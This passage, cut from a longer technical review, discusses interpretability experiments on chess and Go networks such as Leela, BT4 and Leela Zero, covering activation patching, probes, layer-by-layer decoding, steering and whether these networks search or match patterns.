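Researchers could easily check how common this is by playing the first move on both boards, running Leela on the two resulting positions, and comparing the probabilities of the reply. They could then repeat the patching on only the puzzles where the alteration changes the reply.

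One negative result comes from ablation, so it is harder to attribute to the altered boards. In the puzzles with distinct squares, Jenner and colleagues found that cutting L12H12's connection from the third move's square to the reply's square had even less effect than cutting its connection to the first move's square. The cut should have done clear damage if L12H12 passed results back through the reply, as a search program does. L12H12 therefore seems to bypass the opponent's move, though other heads could still take it into account.

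### Erasing a reply can make a move look better

The other reason that Jenner and colleagues give, that suppressing the best reply does not make the first move worse, follows from the definition of the best move. Write W(a, b) for the worth of the position to the player after move a and reply b. If the best reply b* disappears, the opponent has to choose from the rest:

min_{b ≠ b*} W(a, b) ≥ min_b W(a, b).

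If Leela rates a move by the lowest value among the opponent's replies, erasing its representation of the best reply should leave the log-odds of the player's move unchanged or raise them, because a minimum over fewer replies cannot be lower. But the main measure in these experiments is how far those log-odds fall.

The results of Jenner and colleagues would not show a rise in log-odds from patching the reply's square. When that square is distinct, they count it among the "other squares" and keep only the largest reduction from these in each puzzle, so some other square would supply the maximum. Cruz plots the opponent's squares separately, so a large and consistent rise would probably have been visible there. However, those experiments also use altered boards that may leave the reply intact.

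The argument assumes that Leela treats the reply as one of several options open to the opponent. Leela could instead follow a single line in which the reply is a necessary step, and erasing the reply might then have the opposite effect. In the knight puzzle, the rook can give mate only because Black's capture opens the h-file. If Leela follows this line, erasing the capture should make the knight move look worse.

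According to the formula, erasing the capture should make the knight move look better. The capture is Black's only legal reply to the check, so without it the knight move would be checkmate.

The two ways of using a reply would therefore produce opposite changes on the same puzzle. If Leela uses both, the effects could partly cancel, so an average near zero would not show that the reply is unimportant. A better test would use positions where both would produce the same change.

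### A test with a single refutation

The invented position in which White's queen can take a pawn is of this kind. The capture fails only because Black can reply with a knight move that wins the queen. Without that reply, the capture would be worth +0.4, more than the quiet move's +0.1. If Leela rejects the capture because it represents this reply, erasing the reply should raise the capture's probability. The prediction is the same if Leela follows a single line, because without the knight move that line no longer ends with the loss of the queen.

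An experiment to test this could use the existing tools:

1. Find positions in which a move loses to exactly one reply and would otherwise be the best move. Little Demon 2 should give the move a high probability and Leela a low one. Leela should also find the reply once the move is on the board.
2. Alter each board so that the reply no longer works, without changing its target square. In the example, moving a white bishop so that it pins the knight to Black's king would do this. On the altered board, Leela should choose the capture.
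3. Run Leela on the original board and replace the activations on the reply's target square with those from the altered board, one layer at a time.
4. Measure the change in the capture's log-odds and keep the sign, so that rises and falls both count.

Suppose Leela gives the capture a probability of 3.4%, as the search did in the worked example. The log-odds are then ln(0.034 / 0.966) ≈ −3.35. If erasing the reply raised the log-odds by 1.88, the average size of the third move's effect in the other direction, the probability would rise to about 19%. To return to the 80% that the network gave the capture before training on that search, the log-odds would have to rise by 4.73.

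The Lichess puzzle database could supply many of the positions. Cruz notes that each puzzle starts just after a move by the other side. Only one reply keeps the advantage, so taking back the last move often gives a position in which a player chose a move with a single refutation. The puzzle's solution is then the opponent's reply. A conventional engine could remove positions that were already lost before the refuted move, or in which another move was better even without the refutation.

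This test would also have an advantage over measuring lost log-odds, because almost any serious damage to a network can make it miss a good move, but random damage is less likely to make it choose one particular mistake. Damage could still flatten the distribution, raising the probabilities of many unlikely moves, so the experiment would need to show that the capture gains more than other losing moves do. It should also include patches on the target squares of harmless replies and on other squares that the same knight can reach.

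Even if the capture's probability clearly rose, the activations on the reply's square might encode only that a knight there would attack the queen, not that the knight move is the opponent's best option. Adding positions where the knight can make the same attack but the opponent has a better reply would help distinguish these possibilities. An unchanged probability would be harder to interpret, because Leela might store the reply on another square or reject the capture using a general rule about exposed queens.

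A probe could provide complementary evidence from the same positions. It would receive the target square of the capture, rather than that of the best move, and predict where the refuting knight will land. Leela rejects the capture, so the knight move is not part of the line it chooses. If the probe did much better on Leela than on both an untrained copy and a weaker chess network, this would suggest that Leela encodes replies to moves it rejects, which it would need to do to compare moves by their outcomes.

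Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Removing features from the newer BT4 network affected its choice of move in one position, but those features form a general map of the squares an opposing rook defends and do not isolate one reply.

Cruz's two-line experiment comes closer, because one of Leela's two favoured first moves in each position is a mistake with a single likely reply. But the altered boards make both first moves worse, so they cannot show whether the mistake gains probability when its refutation disappears. Testing that would require new alterations that disable the reply. Leela also gives the mistake a probability of at least 30% in every position, so positions where that probability is very low would be better for finding replies that affect its choice.

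## Layer-by-layer decoding of solutions found and then dropped

If Leela represents the right line but gives it too little weight, it will choose a wrong move, and tests that use only puzzles it solves will miss the case. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a full set of move probabilities from every layer and found that some middle layers solve puzzles that the full network gets wrong. Their 2026 revision, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, investigates why.

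### Reading a move from every layer

The method, known as the logit lens, comes from research on language models. It shows which move Leela would choose if the remaining layers added nothing.

Each of Leela's layers has two stages: the attention heads, then a small "feed-forward" network that processes each square separately. Each stage computes an update f(h) from the current numbers h, adds it to a scaled copy of h, and normalises the result:

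h ← norm(α·h + f(h)), with α ≈ 2.34.

To decode layer 8, Sandmann and colleagues set f to zero in layers 9 to 14 but keep the normalisation, because the policy output takes normalised numbers as input. They leave out the constants the normalisation usually adds, which changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The ordinary policy output then turns the numbers on all 64 squares into move probabilities.

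Some versions of the method train a decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. The researchers trained nothing new, because such decoders would tend to hide the disagreements between layers that they were looking for.

A low probability for a move at an early layer may mean that Leela has not found the move yet, or that the layer encodes it in a form the policy output cannot decode. The readout also covers only the player's own legal moves, so it cannot show whether a layer predicts a particular reply by the opponent.

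Each pair of decoded layers played 400 games in a tournament. The rating was 609 for layer 0, 993 for layer 5 and 1082 for layer 10, so the middle layers add little. The rating then rose to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. More than half of the total gain comes after layer 10. This fits Jenner and colleagues' finding that L12H12 brings information about the third move to the first move's square in layer 12, though many other things change in those layers.

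The move rankings change less steadily from layer to layer than the ratings do. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the early layers' rankings were negatively correlated with the final layer's. The correlation stayed low until about layer 12 and then rose sharply. In GPT-2, an early language model, the same measure rises almost linearly.

The knight puzzle follows this pattern. From layer 4 to layer 8, the leading move is a rook move to c4, which attacks Black's queen and peaks at 69.4%. The knight move takes the lead at layer 9 with only 14.7% and climbs to 53.1% at layer 12. It drops to 33.2% at layer 13, where a quiet pawn move rises, and finishes at 70.7%.

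### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, called forgotten puzzles, the solution is the top move at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the L12H12 ablation on 8,648 of these. They selected them in much the same way as the solved puzzles, so Leela still gives more than 50% to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves have been played. It can therefore complete the winning line if the first move is made for it.

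The solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of these puzzles. In 68.3%, Leela's final choice is a quiet move instead. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks of different sizes and generations.

The definition is fairly loose, because the correct move needs to lead at only one layer, and early layers often favour captures and checks whether or not they work. By layer 13, the correct move ranks first in only 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Some final decisions are also very close. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice that forces mate ends on 35.99%, behind a pawn move on 36.12%.

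### A forced mate, layer by layer

The paper's main example is much clearer. Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen, which gives check, and every other move loses. The table tracks this capture and the move Leela finally prefers, a queen retreat to c8.

| Layer | Queen takes f1 | Queen to c8 | Most likely other move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.1% | Rook to d2, 41.1% |
| 0 | 45.7% | <0.1% | Queen takes h2, 23.8% |
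| 5 | 66.5% | <0.1% | Queen takes h2, 23.6% |
| 10 | 59.3% | <0.1% | Queen takes h2, 25.9% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% | Queen takes h2, 3.3% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | Knight to c7, 12.5% |
| Final | 5.8% | 37.0% | Queen to d7, 24.7% |

The correct move already has the highest probability at layer 0, but that is weak evidence that Leela has found the mate. The queen's four possible captures together get 98% of the probability at that layer, and three of them lose.

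At layer 12, the probability of the winning capture rises from 60.3% to 88.3% and the losing captures become less likely, so something now separates the capture that works from those that only look similar. The last two layers then reverse the choice, lowering the log-odds of the winning capture by about 4.8, far more than the average drop of 1.88 from patching the third move's square in solved puzzles.

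Even the remaining 5.8% depends partly on the future move. It fell to 1.0% when Sandmann and colleagues cut the single connection in L12H12 from the third move's square to the first move's square.

### Look-ahead in puzzles that Leela gets wrong

The same researchers repeated the other look-ahead tests on these puzzles. After the usual exclusions, 5,597 puzzles remained for patching. Patching the third move's square again had a much larger effect than patching most other squares. They counted look-ahead as present in a puzzle if this effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square, which was true for 85.9% of the puzzles.

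L12H12 still carries the information, as the earlier ablations on these puzzles showed. The researchers also tested four other heads that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* had linked to look-ahead. Cutting the same connection had a similar effect in L12H17 and L13H3, but no visible effect in L11H10 or L11H13.

On forgotten puzzles, probes find the third move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network also do worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The probe receives the target square of the correct first move, so the 79% accuracy shows that Leela encodes what would follow that move, but not that Leela favors it over other moves.

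Sandmann and colleagues conclude that Leela computes the correct solution but does not use it. Patching and ablation give good evidence that Leela represents the player's third move and that this representation still raises the first move's probability. Leela can therefore represent a future line without that line deciding its move. Likewise, even a perfect probe for the opponent's reply would not show whether Leela properly accounts for that reply when choosing a move.

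It is less clear whether Leela has calculated that the line wins. Its value output gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% on forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% on solved ones. After the correct first move is played, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%. In the mate example, the winning chance rises from 1.4% to 99.8%.

The researchers offer an explanation that is consistent with Leela having found the win. The value output learns from the results of games, so it should reflect how play is likely to continue, including mistakes. They weighted the winning chance after each legal move by the probability that Leela gives the move. The result averaged 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly. The low estimate could therefore come from the low probability that Leela gives the winning move. But one would also expect a low estimate if Leela had represented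 the key future move without fully evaluating it, and the averages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What the training search would have taught

The network may make the wrong choice because training rewarded it. If the training search also rejected these sacrifices, the network would have learned to reject them.

To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search with its original settings on every puzzle. On forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of cases. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. The table compares this target with Leela's output.

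| Measure | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the training target on the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of the solution at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution in the final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles where layer 13 is closer to the target than the final output is | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The training target is correct, so the objective does not explain the error. These positions most likely never came up in training. On the solved puzzles, the last layer raises the median probability of the solution from 46.9% to 79.5%. It plausibly applies a rule that improves predictions in most positions but is wrong in these.

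Search recovers most of the forgotten moves. With a budget of eight positions, the full engine finds the first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles, and with 800 it finds 97.8%. If the policy comes from layer 13 instead, the engine finds the first move in 75.3% of these puzzles with a budget of eight.

### A late preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the rule is a preference for safe moves. To measure it, they used Stockfish 8, an older engine whose evaluation is a sum of separate, human-written terms such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a term c, written Δc(m). They then averaged over the probabilities π(m) decoded from a layer:

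preference = Σ_m π(m) · Δc(m).

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 0.5 and a quiet move raises it by 0.2. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 80% and the quiet move 20%, its preference for king safety is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.36. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, the preference becomes +0.06.

In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

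This shift alone is not strong evidence, because the late layers play much better, and better players leave fewer pieces undefended. The measurements also come from ordinary positions, so they do not show that the same preference makes the network drop the correct move in a forgotten puzzle.

### Steering Leela towards riskier moves

The researchers therefore changed the preference directly. For each term and layer, they calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for that term. They averaged the answer over 10,000 game positions and all 64 squares, which gave one direction v of 768 numbers. They then shifted every square along it:

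h′ = h + s · n · v,

where v has length 1, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and s is the strength. A negative s weakens the preference.

Steering worked best when it weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, with s = −0.5. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, steering raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The researchers chose the strength on half of the puzzles and tested it on the other half, over 200 random splits, to avoid overstating the gain.

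They then applied the same setting to the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose it. After they removed the few that also appeared in the general set, steering recovered the solution in 71.7% of the remaining 8,595.

One objection is that nearly all the solutions are captures, checks or sacrifices, so anything that makes Leela more likely to play such moves should help, whatever caused the original error. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. In those puzzles, it cannot have restored a correct first choice that a later layer overrode.

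Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection by measuring how closely each Stockfish term tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that track them more closely do tend to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a correlation of 0.45. But all four safety-related terms recovered more than this correlation predicts, the opponent's threats by the most and the player's own king safety only slightly. The player's own king safety also helped only in the last layers. Random directions did much worse than the main safety-related terms.

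Further support comes from steering at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king, which recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the general set. In these puzzles, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. The steering therefore seems to work mainly by weakening the final layer's effect, rather than by helping Leela find the move sooner.

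There is fairly good evidence that a late preference for caution contributes to these errors, but how Leela implements it is unknown. The last layer's feed-forward stage produces a much larger update than those in earlier layers, and the researchers think it plays a dominant role, but they have not identified the computation inside it. Their causal tests also cover only one network.

The Stockfish terms are also stand-ins, since they score the position right after the player's move without following the line further. A sacrificed piece that the opponent can take counts as a threat against the player, even if taking it leads to mate. The late layers might be doing something similar, giving weight to the opponent's immediate capture but too little to what comes after it. That would be a crude way of anticipating a reply. However, a general tendency to avoid leaving pieces where they can be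 taken would produce the same errors, and no experiment has distinguished between these explanations.

It is also unclear why steering makes Leela fail some puzzles it had previously solved. With the best setting, Leela solved 519 additional puzzles in the general set but failed 129 it had solved before. With the layer 2 setting, it failed 186 such puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that not every puzzle benefits from less caution, which is reasonable, but they do not explain how the puzzles Leela loses differ from the others. Puzzles also reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so the same steering could easily make Leela a worse player overall.

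## Tests of whether the network searches or matches patterns

The third-move effects in Leela could come from a general procedure for calculating ahead or from a very large store of tactical patterns. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the second explanation. It claims that a network without any general method of calculation would produce the same patching and probe results.

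### Multi-move patterns

"Search" here means a general algorithm that takes the network's guesses about likely moves, works through the positions they lead to, and evaluates each one. Human players call this calculation. The alternative is matching a multi-move pattern, which is a learned rule about the current board whose conditions include what the pieces will be able to do later.

The author used the knight puzzle to explain the difference in a comment on Jenner and colleagues' post about their paper. A network might first learn that knight to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions. For example, the move fails if a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a rule needs information about h4 because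 the rook has to land there safely. Patching h4 would therefore make the knight move less likely even if the network never calculated the line.

The two accounts imply different behavior when an exception was absent from the network's training games. Suppose none of those games contained a bishop blocking this mate. A network that searches would still find the block, because it encodes how bishops move. A network that matches patterns might encode this too, but nothing in its training would link the bishop's block to the knight move.

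Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule about blocked mates might apply only to a rook on h4, to any rook mate on the h-file, to all rook mates, or to bishop mates as well. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing its attention heads, which seem to do the same job in many kinds of position. The author did not insist on a sharp boundary but considered everything Jenner had described to be pattern recognition.

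If look-ahead only means using a representation of a future move, matching a multi-move pattern can count as look-ahead, because one of the pattern's conditions is what the rook can do on h4. The disagreement is then about how general the mechanism is, which interventions on familiar tactics cannot measure.

The author proposed two experiments that could distinguish search from pattern matching. In one, a network learns both to choose moves and to predict whether a position is a forced mate, but the training data for the second task leaves out one tactical motif. A network that calculates could still recognise these mates by following its own moves to the end. The author expected the trained network to recognise few or none of them. Jenner expected it to succeed if the omitted motif was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates.

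The other idea was to train Leela further on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings. A general method of following lines of play would still help when the opponent's aim changes, unlike patterns learned from the replies of an opponent trying to win. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly through something closer to pattern recognition than search.

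### Composed problems and Leela's winning chances

The problems used to test Leela came from a set of 193,704 collected from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems to be hard to guess, and the positions seldom resemble those in games. Removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish left 54,424. In many of these, White is winning easily and only has to find the fastest mate, which Leela never learned to do. The test therefore included only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves, as is usual for chess problems.

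Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems, far more than guessing would achieve. A further test used the value output to check whether Leela had also found the win. If it had found a forced mate, that output should have shown a near-certain win.

When Leela found the first move of a mate, it put White's winning chance at about 40% on average, however long the mate was, compared with about 30% when it missed the move. Even in problems that Leela solved, the estimate fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material, although a player who has seen a forced mate can ignore material. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, while players who calculate find longer mates harder.

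The paper allows that a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead would fit these results, but rules out "deliberate calculation" as the source of a substantial part of Leela's skill.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often chose the right move because it looked natural, without seeing why it worked. In the original experiments, the researchers had removed puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, so a correct answer was better evidence that Leela had noticed the tactic. The author had considered such a filter but expected critics to object that it selected puzzles these networks are bad at. Jenner agreed that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and had noted elsewhere that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. But Jenner thought the puzzles were too unusual to justify "ruling out" a larger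 role.

Later figures from Sandmann and colleagues support Jenner's reply. On Lichess puzzles that the weak network fails, Leela's average winning chance was about 41 percentage points higher for solved puzzles than for forgotten ones, compared with a gap of about 10 on the composed problems. So in positions from real games, Leela's evaluation is much higher when it chooses the right move. Part of the gap may be a selection effect, since the solved puzzles are ones where Leela was confident in its moves.

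The result for longer mates also reverses in positions from real games. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested the newer BT4 network on Lichess mates and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move by the player kept the mate.

| Mate in | Whole line solved | Implied accuracy on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 75.2% |

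A longer line offers more chances to go wrong, so some decline is inevitable. The last column removes this effect by dividing each result by the one above it. This correction assumes that, after the first move, the rest of a mate in five is as hard as an average mate in four. Even with this correction, the first move gets harder to find as the mate gets longer.

The post's author suggests that the composed problems may show the opposite trend because a short mate leaves the composer little room for surprises after the first move. Accuracy by length does little to distinguish calculation from pattern matching. A decline with length fits calculation, but it also fits pattern matching, because long combinations are more varied and each one is rarer in training.

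The same researchers also trained BT4 further on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 rating points. If the puzzles had taught BT4 a general method of calculation, one would expect it to play better. It may have learned to calculate better but lost its judgement in quiet positions, or it may only have learned to expect a tactic in every position.

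### Controls that change what an intervention means

Interventions provide the strongest evidence that Leela uses look-ahead, but they can be misleading. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (ICML 2026) shows this in the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to imitate Stockfish. The paper examines absolute pins, in which a piece may not move because that would expose its own king to check.

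A linear probe on the trained network's activations detected pins much better than probes on the raw board, on an untrained network or with random labels. The researchers then shifted the activations along a "pin direction", based on the average difference between positions with and without a pin. The shift changed the network's predictions of the game's result, as expected if the network uses pins to evaluate positions.

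However, shifts of the same size along a placebo direction had a larger effect. The placebo direction was for a broader fact, whether a king is in line with a queen, rook or bishop. Such a line is necessary for a pin but can exist without one. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, so the placebo did not simply duplicate the pin direction. The change in the predictions is therefore weak evidence that the network uses pins in particular.

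The intervention also rarely changed the recommended move. It far more often changed the bucket, or range, into which this network sorted a predicted result. For example, lowering the predicted results of three moves from 62%, 55% and 40% to 57%, 50% and 35% leaves the same move ranked first.

The problem with buckets hardly affects the Leela results. Jenner and colleagues measured the odds of the correct move against all other moves, and those odds do not change if every score falls by the same amount. Cutting the connection in L12H12 also changed which move ranked first at the second-to-last layer in some puzzles.

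The placebo result is more relevant. Jenner and colleagues compared the third move's square with every other square, including others that the same piece could reach. But the activations on those squares may be almost the same on the original and altered boards, in which case patching them would do little even if Leela relied on them. A control closer to the placebo would change the activations on h4 by a similar amount for a reason unrelated to the mate, such as a new piece that a rook on h4 would attack. If this reduced the odds of the knight move just as much, the original effect would be weak evidence that Leela was looking ahead to the mate.

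In the pin study, the probe and the intervention worked best at different layers, both in this network and in one with 9 million parameters. The mismatch is smaller in Leela, where patching the third move's square has the most effect one or two layers before the probe peaks. Leela's mismatch may arise because L12H12 has copied the information to another square by the time the probe peaks, so patching the original square no longer removes it.

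A head can also look more specialised than it is if researchers test it on too narrow a set of positions. *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026) examines a small version of Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. Like Leela, it has one sequence position for each square of the board. Ablating one head lowered the score of knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, by an average of 2.78. Ablating any other head in that layer changed the score by no more than 0.14, so the first head looked like a fork detector.

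But when a pawn made the fork, ablating the head changed the score by only 0.10, and in the opposite direction. Further tests on ordinary knight moves showed that the head mostly evaluates how good such moves are. Ablating it lowered the scores of good knight moves and raised those of bad ones. The largest rise was 0.78, for bad moves that attacked nothing.

A similar risk applies to L12H12, because most of the evidence for its role comes from one kind of tactic. But this evidence is more specific, because it concerns a single connection between two squares rather than the whole head.

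### Unfamiliar positions and changed rules

If a network has learned a general way to look ahead, that method should still work in positions unlike those in its training data. To test this, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on moves chosen by Stockfish. They removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as those with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones, and allowed it to choose illegal moves.

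| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards full of white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzle results are the best evidence of generalisation. The network found the whole solution in 54.7% of puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. But the extra piece in the unfamiliar sets may have had no part in many of the tactics, so the network could still have solved those puzzles by matching a familiar pattern.

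On boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks, the network's move was among Stockfish's ten best only 13.8% of the time. This seems to be its clearest failure, but White's advantage there is so large that many other moves must also win, so the network could be missing quick mates rather than playing losing moves. Shuffled starting positions also have many reasonable first moves, so whole games are a better test.

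Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Its Lichess ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that people lose the benefit of memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. That would make the network's play in Chess960 look better against people than against Stockfish.

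The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished last, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black, although about 96% of its moves were legal. This result is weak evidence about look-ahead. The input doesn't indicate that the goal has changed, so even a network that calculated perfectly would be calculating towards the wrong goal.

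In a second study, unfamiliar positions made it harder to read concepts from a network's activations. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, trained probes on the same network as the pin study, using standard positions labelled with six strategic ideas. They tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960 games. For example, the accuracy of the best type of probe fell from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts and from 77.2% to 72.9% on control of the centre.

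Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their abstract reports a 10–20% drop in probe accuracy, but their detailed results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the concept and type of probe. The labels for the two sets came from different sources, so the probes may have transferred badly partly because the annotators applied the concepts differently. The concepts also describe the current board rather than future moves.

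Neither study tested for representations of future moves, so neither can show whether a failure came from faulty look-ahead or from something else, such as poor judgement of quiet positions. Repeating the L12H12 ablation on the composed problems that Leela solves would be a more direct test. If the ablation hurt performance as much as it does on Lichess puzzles, the mechanism would clearly extend beyond familiar positions, whereas if it had no effect, Leela would probably be finding the first moves in some other way.

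### How a Go network reads ladders

The board game Go offers a test with much longer forced lines. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures an opposing group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. In a ladder, the attacker leaves the defender's group with one empty point, the defender extends the group to escape, and the attacker again reduces it to one. The stones form a staircase across the board until the defender runs out of room at the edge. The group escapes if the defender already has a stone, called a ladder breaker, in the ladder's path. Whether to start a ladder therefore depends on a long line in which every second move is the opponent's.

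Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero, an open-source Go network trained the same way as AlphaZero, judges ladders in a single pass. Du built pairs of boards that were identical except that one had a ladder breaker, and measured the probability the network assigned to the move that continues the ladder. The probability averaged 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network takes the breaker into account.

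Du then used activation patching to find out where this happens. The network has 40 layers with 256 channels each, and a channel holds one number for each point on the board. Du copied only channel 118 from the board with a breaker to the board without one. Doing this in just the first five layers produced 79.9% of the breaker's full effect, enough on average to lower the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced only 15.7% of the effect.

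The network reaches this judgement too early to have played the ladder out one move per layer. In one of Du's examples, the breaker is about seven points from the ladder move. Information travels at most two points per layer, so it needs at least four layers to cover that distance. Channel 118 records the breaker by about the fourth layer. A ladder takes two moves by each side to advance one point diagonally, so it would need more than 20 moves to reach the breaker.

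When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the network's choice of move changed completely, but channel 118 stayed almost the same. The channel seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, and later layers use this information if there is a ladder. Du focused on ladders that run in one direction, and related work found separate channels for the other three. The network was also much worse at judging ladders when more or fewer of their moves had already been played than is usual in its training games.

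This is close to the multi-move pattern described in the sceptical post. The network gets the result of a long line right using a shortcut that depends on stones already on the board and works less well in unfamiliar cases. Every move by the defender is forced, so the network can take all the replies into account without representing any individually. It may handle the forced pawn capture in the knight puzzle the same way.

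In chess, by contrast, patching Leela's activations has a large effect at a square that is empty on both boards and matters only because a piece will land there later. Du found a channel in Leela Zero that carries information about a stone already in place, but did not test whether the network also represents the points where the next stones would go. The ladder results show that a network can judge a forced line without step-by-step look-ahead, but they do not show that Leela does so in chess.

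### Representing, using and comparing future moves

Arguments about whether Leela searches combine three claims that each need a different kind of test: that it represents a future move, that it uses this representation to choose its current move, and that it compares several lines of play.

Probes test whether the network represents a future move, and their evidence is strong for the player's third move and weaker for the opponent's reply. The sceptic's test of winning chances does not show whether Leela represents a move, because Leela could represent the rook's move to h4 and still fail to recognise it as mate.

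Patching and ablation test whether the network's choice of move depends on information about future moves. As Jenner told Filan, these experiments are less obviously about look-ahead than the probes are. Treating their results as evidence of look-ahead requires interpretation, and the controls in the pin study apply to that step. Together, the experiments and probes provide good evidence that Leela uses the player's third move in some puzzles, but there is no comparable evidence that it uses the opponent's reply.

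Testing whether Leela compares lines requires at least two lines. A network could examine one promising line and, if it looks bad, fall back on a generally safe move. Jenner describes this as look-ahead that arguably isn't search, and strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does more than this, but has only anecdotal evidence. The two-line experiment in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* showed that both lines affect Leela's choice, but not that Leela compares their outcomes.

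Measurements in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* suggest that BT4 works out its candidate moves largely separately. On average, the 100 features with the most influence on the probability of its most likely move and the 100 with the most influence on that of its second most likely move had only about 13 in common. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, but those for the other move by only 1.8%.

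If BT4 compared the outcomes of lines before its output, the two sets of features should influence each other more. The results fit better with a network that scores each move separately and picks the highest score at the policy output. However, BT4 computes each move's score from that move's own source and target squares, which would keep the two sets separate even if it did compare lines. A comparison could also depend on features outside the top 100, or happen only in the sharp tactical positions where look-ahead seems to matter most.

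## Best reply or model of another player

In the knight puzzle, Black has only one legal answer to the check. If Leela encodes the pawn capture, as the probes suggest but do not prove, the encoded move could be any of three things:

- **The best reply.** This is b*, the move that leaves the player worst off. It depends only on the position and the rules.
- **A self-prediction.** This is the move that Leela would choose if it were playing the opponent's side: b_self = argmax_b p_θ(b | T(s, a)), where T(s, a) is the position after the player's move a and p_θ is Leela's policy output with the board turned around. It depends on Leela's weights as well as the position, so it includes Leela's mistakes.
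- **An opponent model.** This is a prediction about a particular player: b_opp = argmax_b P(b | T(s, a), e), where e is evidence about that player, such as a rating or earlier games. It can change while the position stays the same.

All three give the pawn capture here, so this puzzle cannot show which one Leela encodes. They can differ only when the opponent has a choice.

### A tree in which knowing the opponent matters

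In a small invented game, White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The table gives the value of each outcome to White.

| White's move | Black's best reply | Black's other reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | −1 | +5 |

Minimax is the rule of choosing the move whose worst outcome is best:

max( min(+1, +2), min(−1, +5) ) = max(+1, −1) = +1.

White therefore plays A, which brings at least +1 whoever is playing Black.

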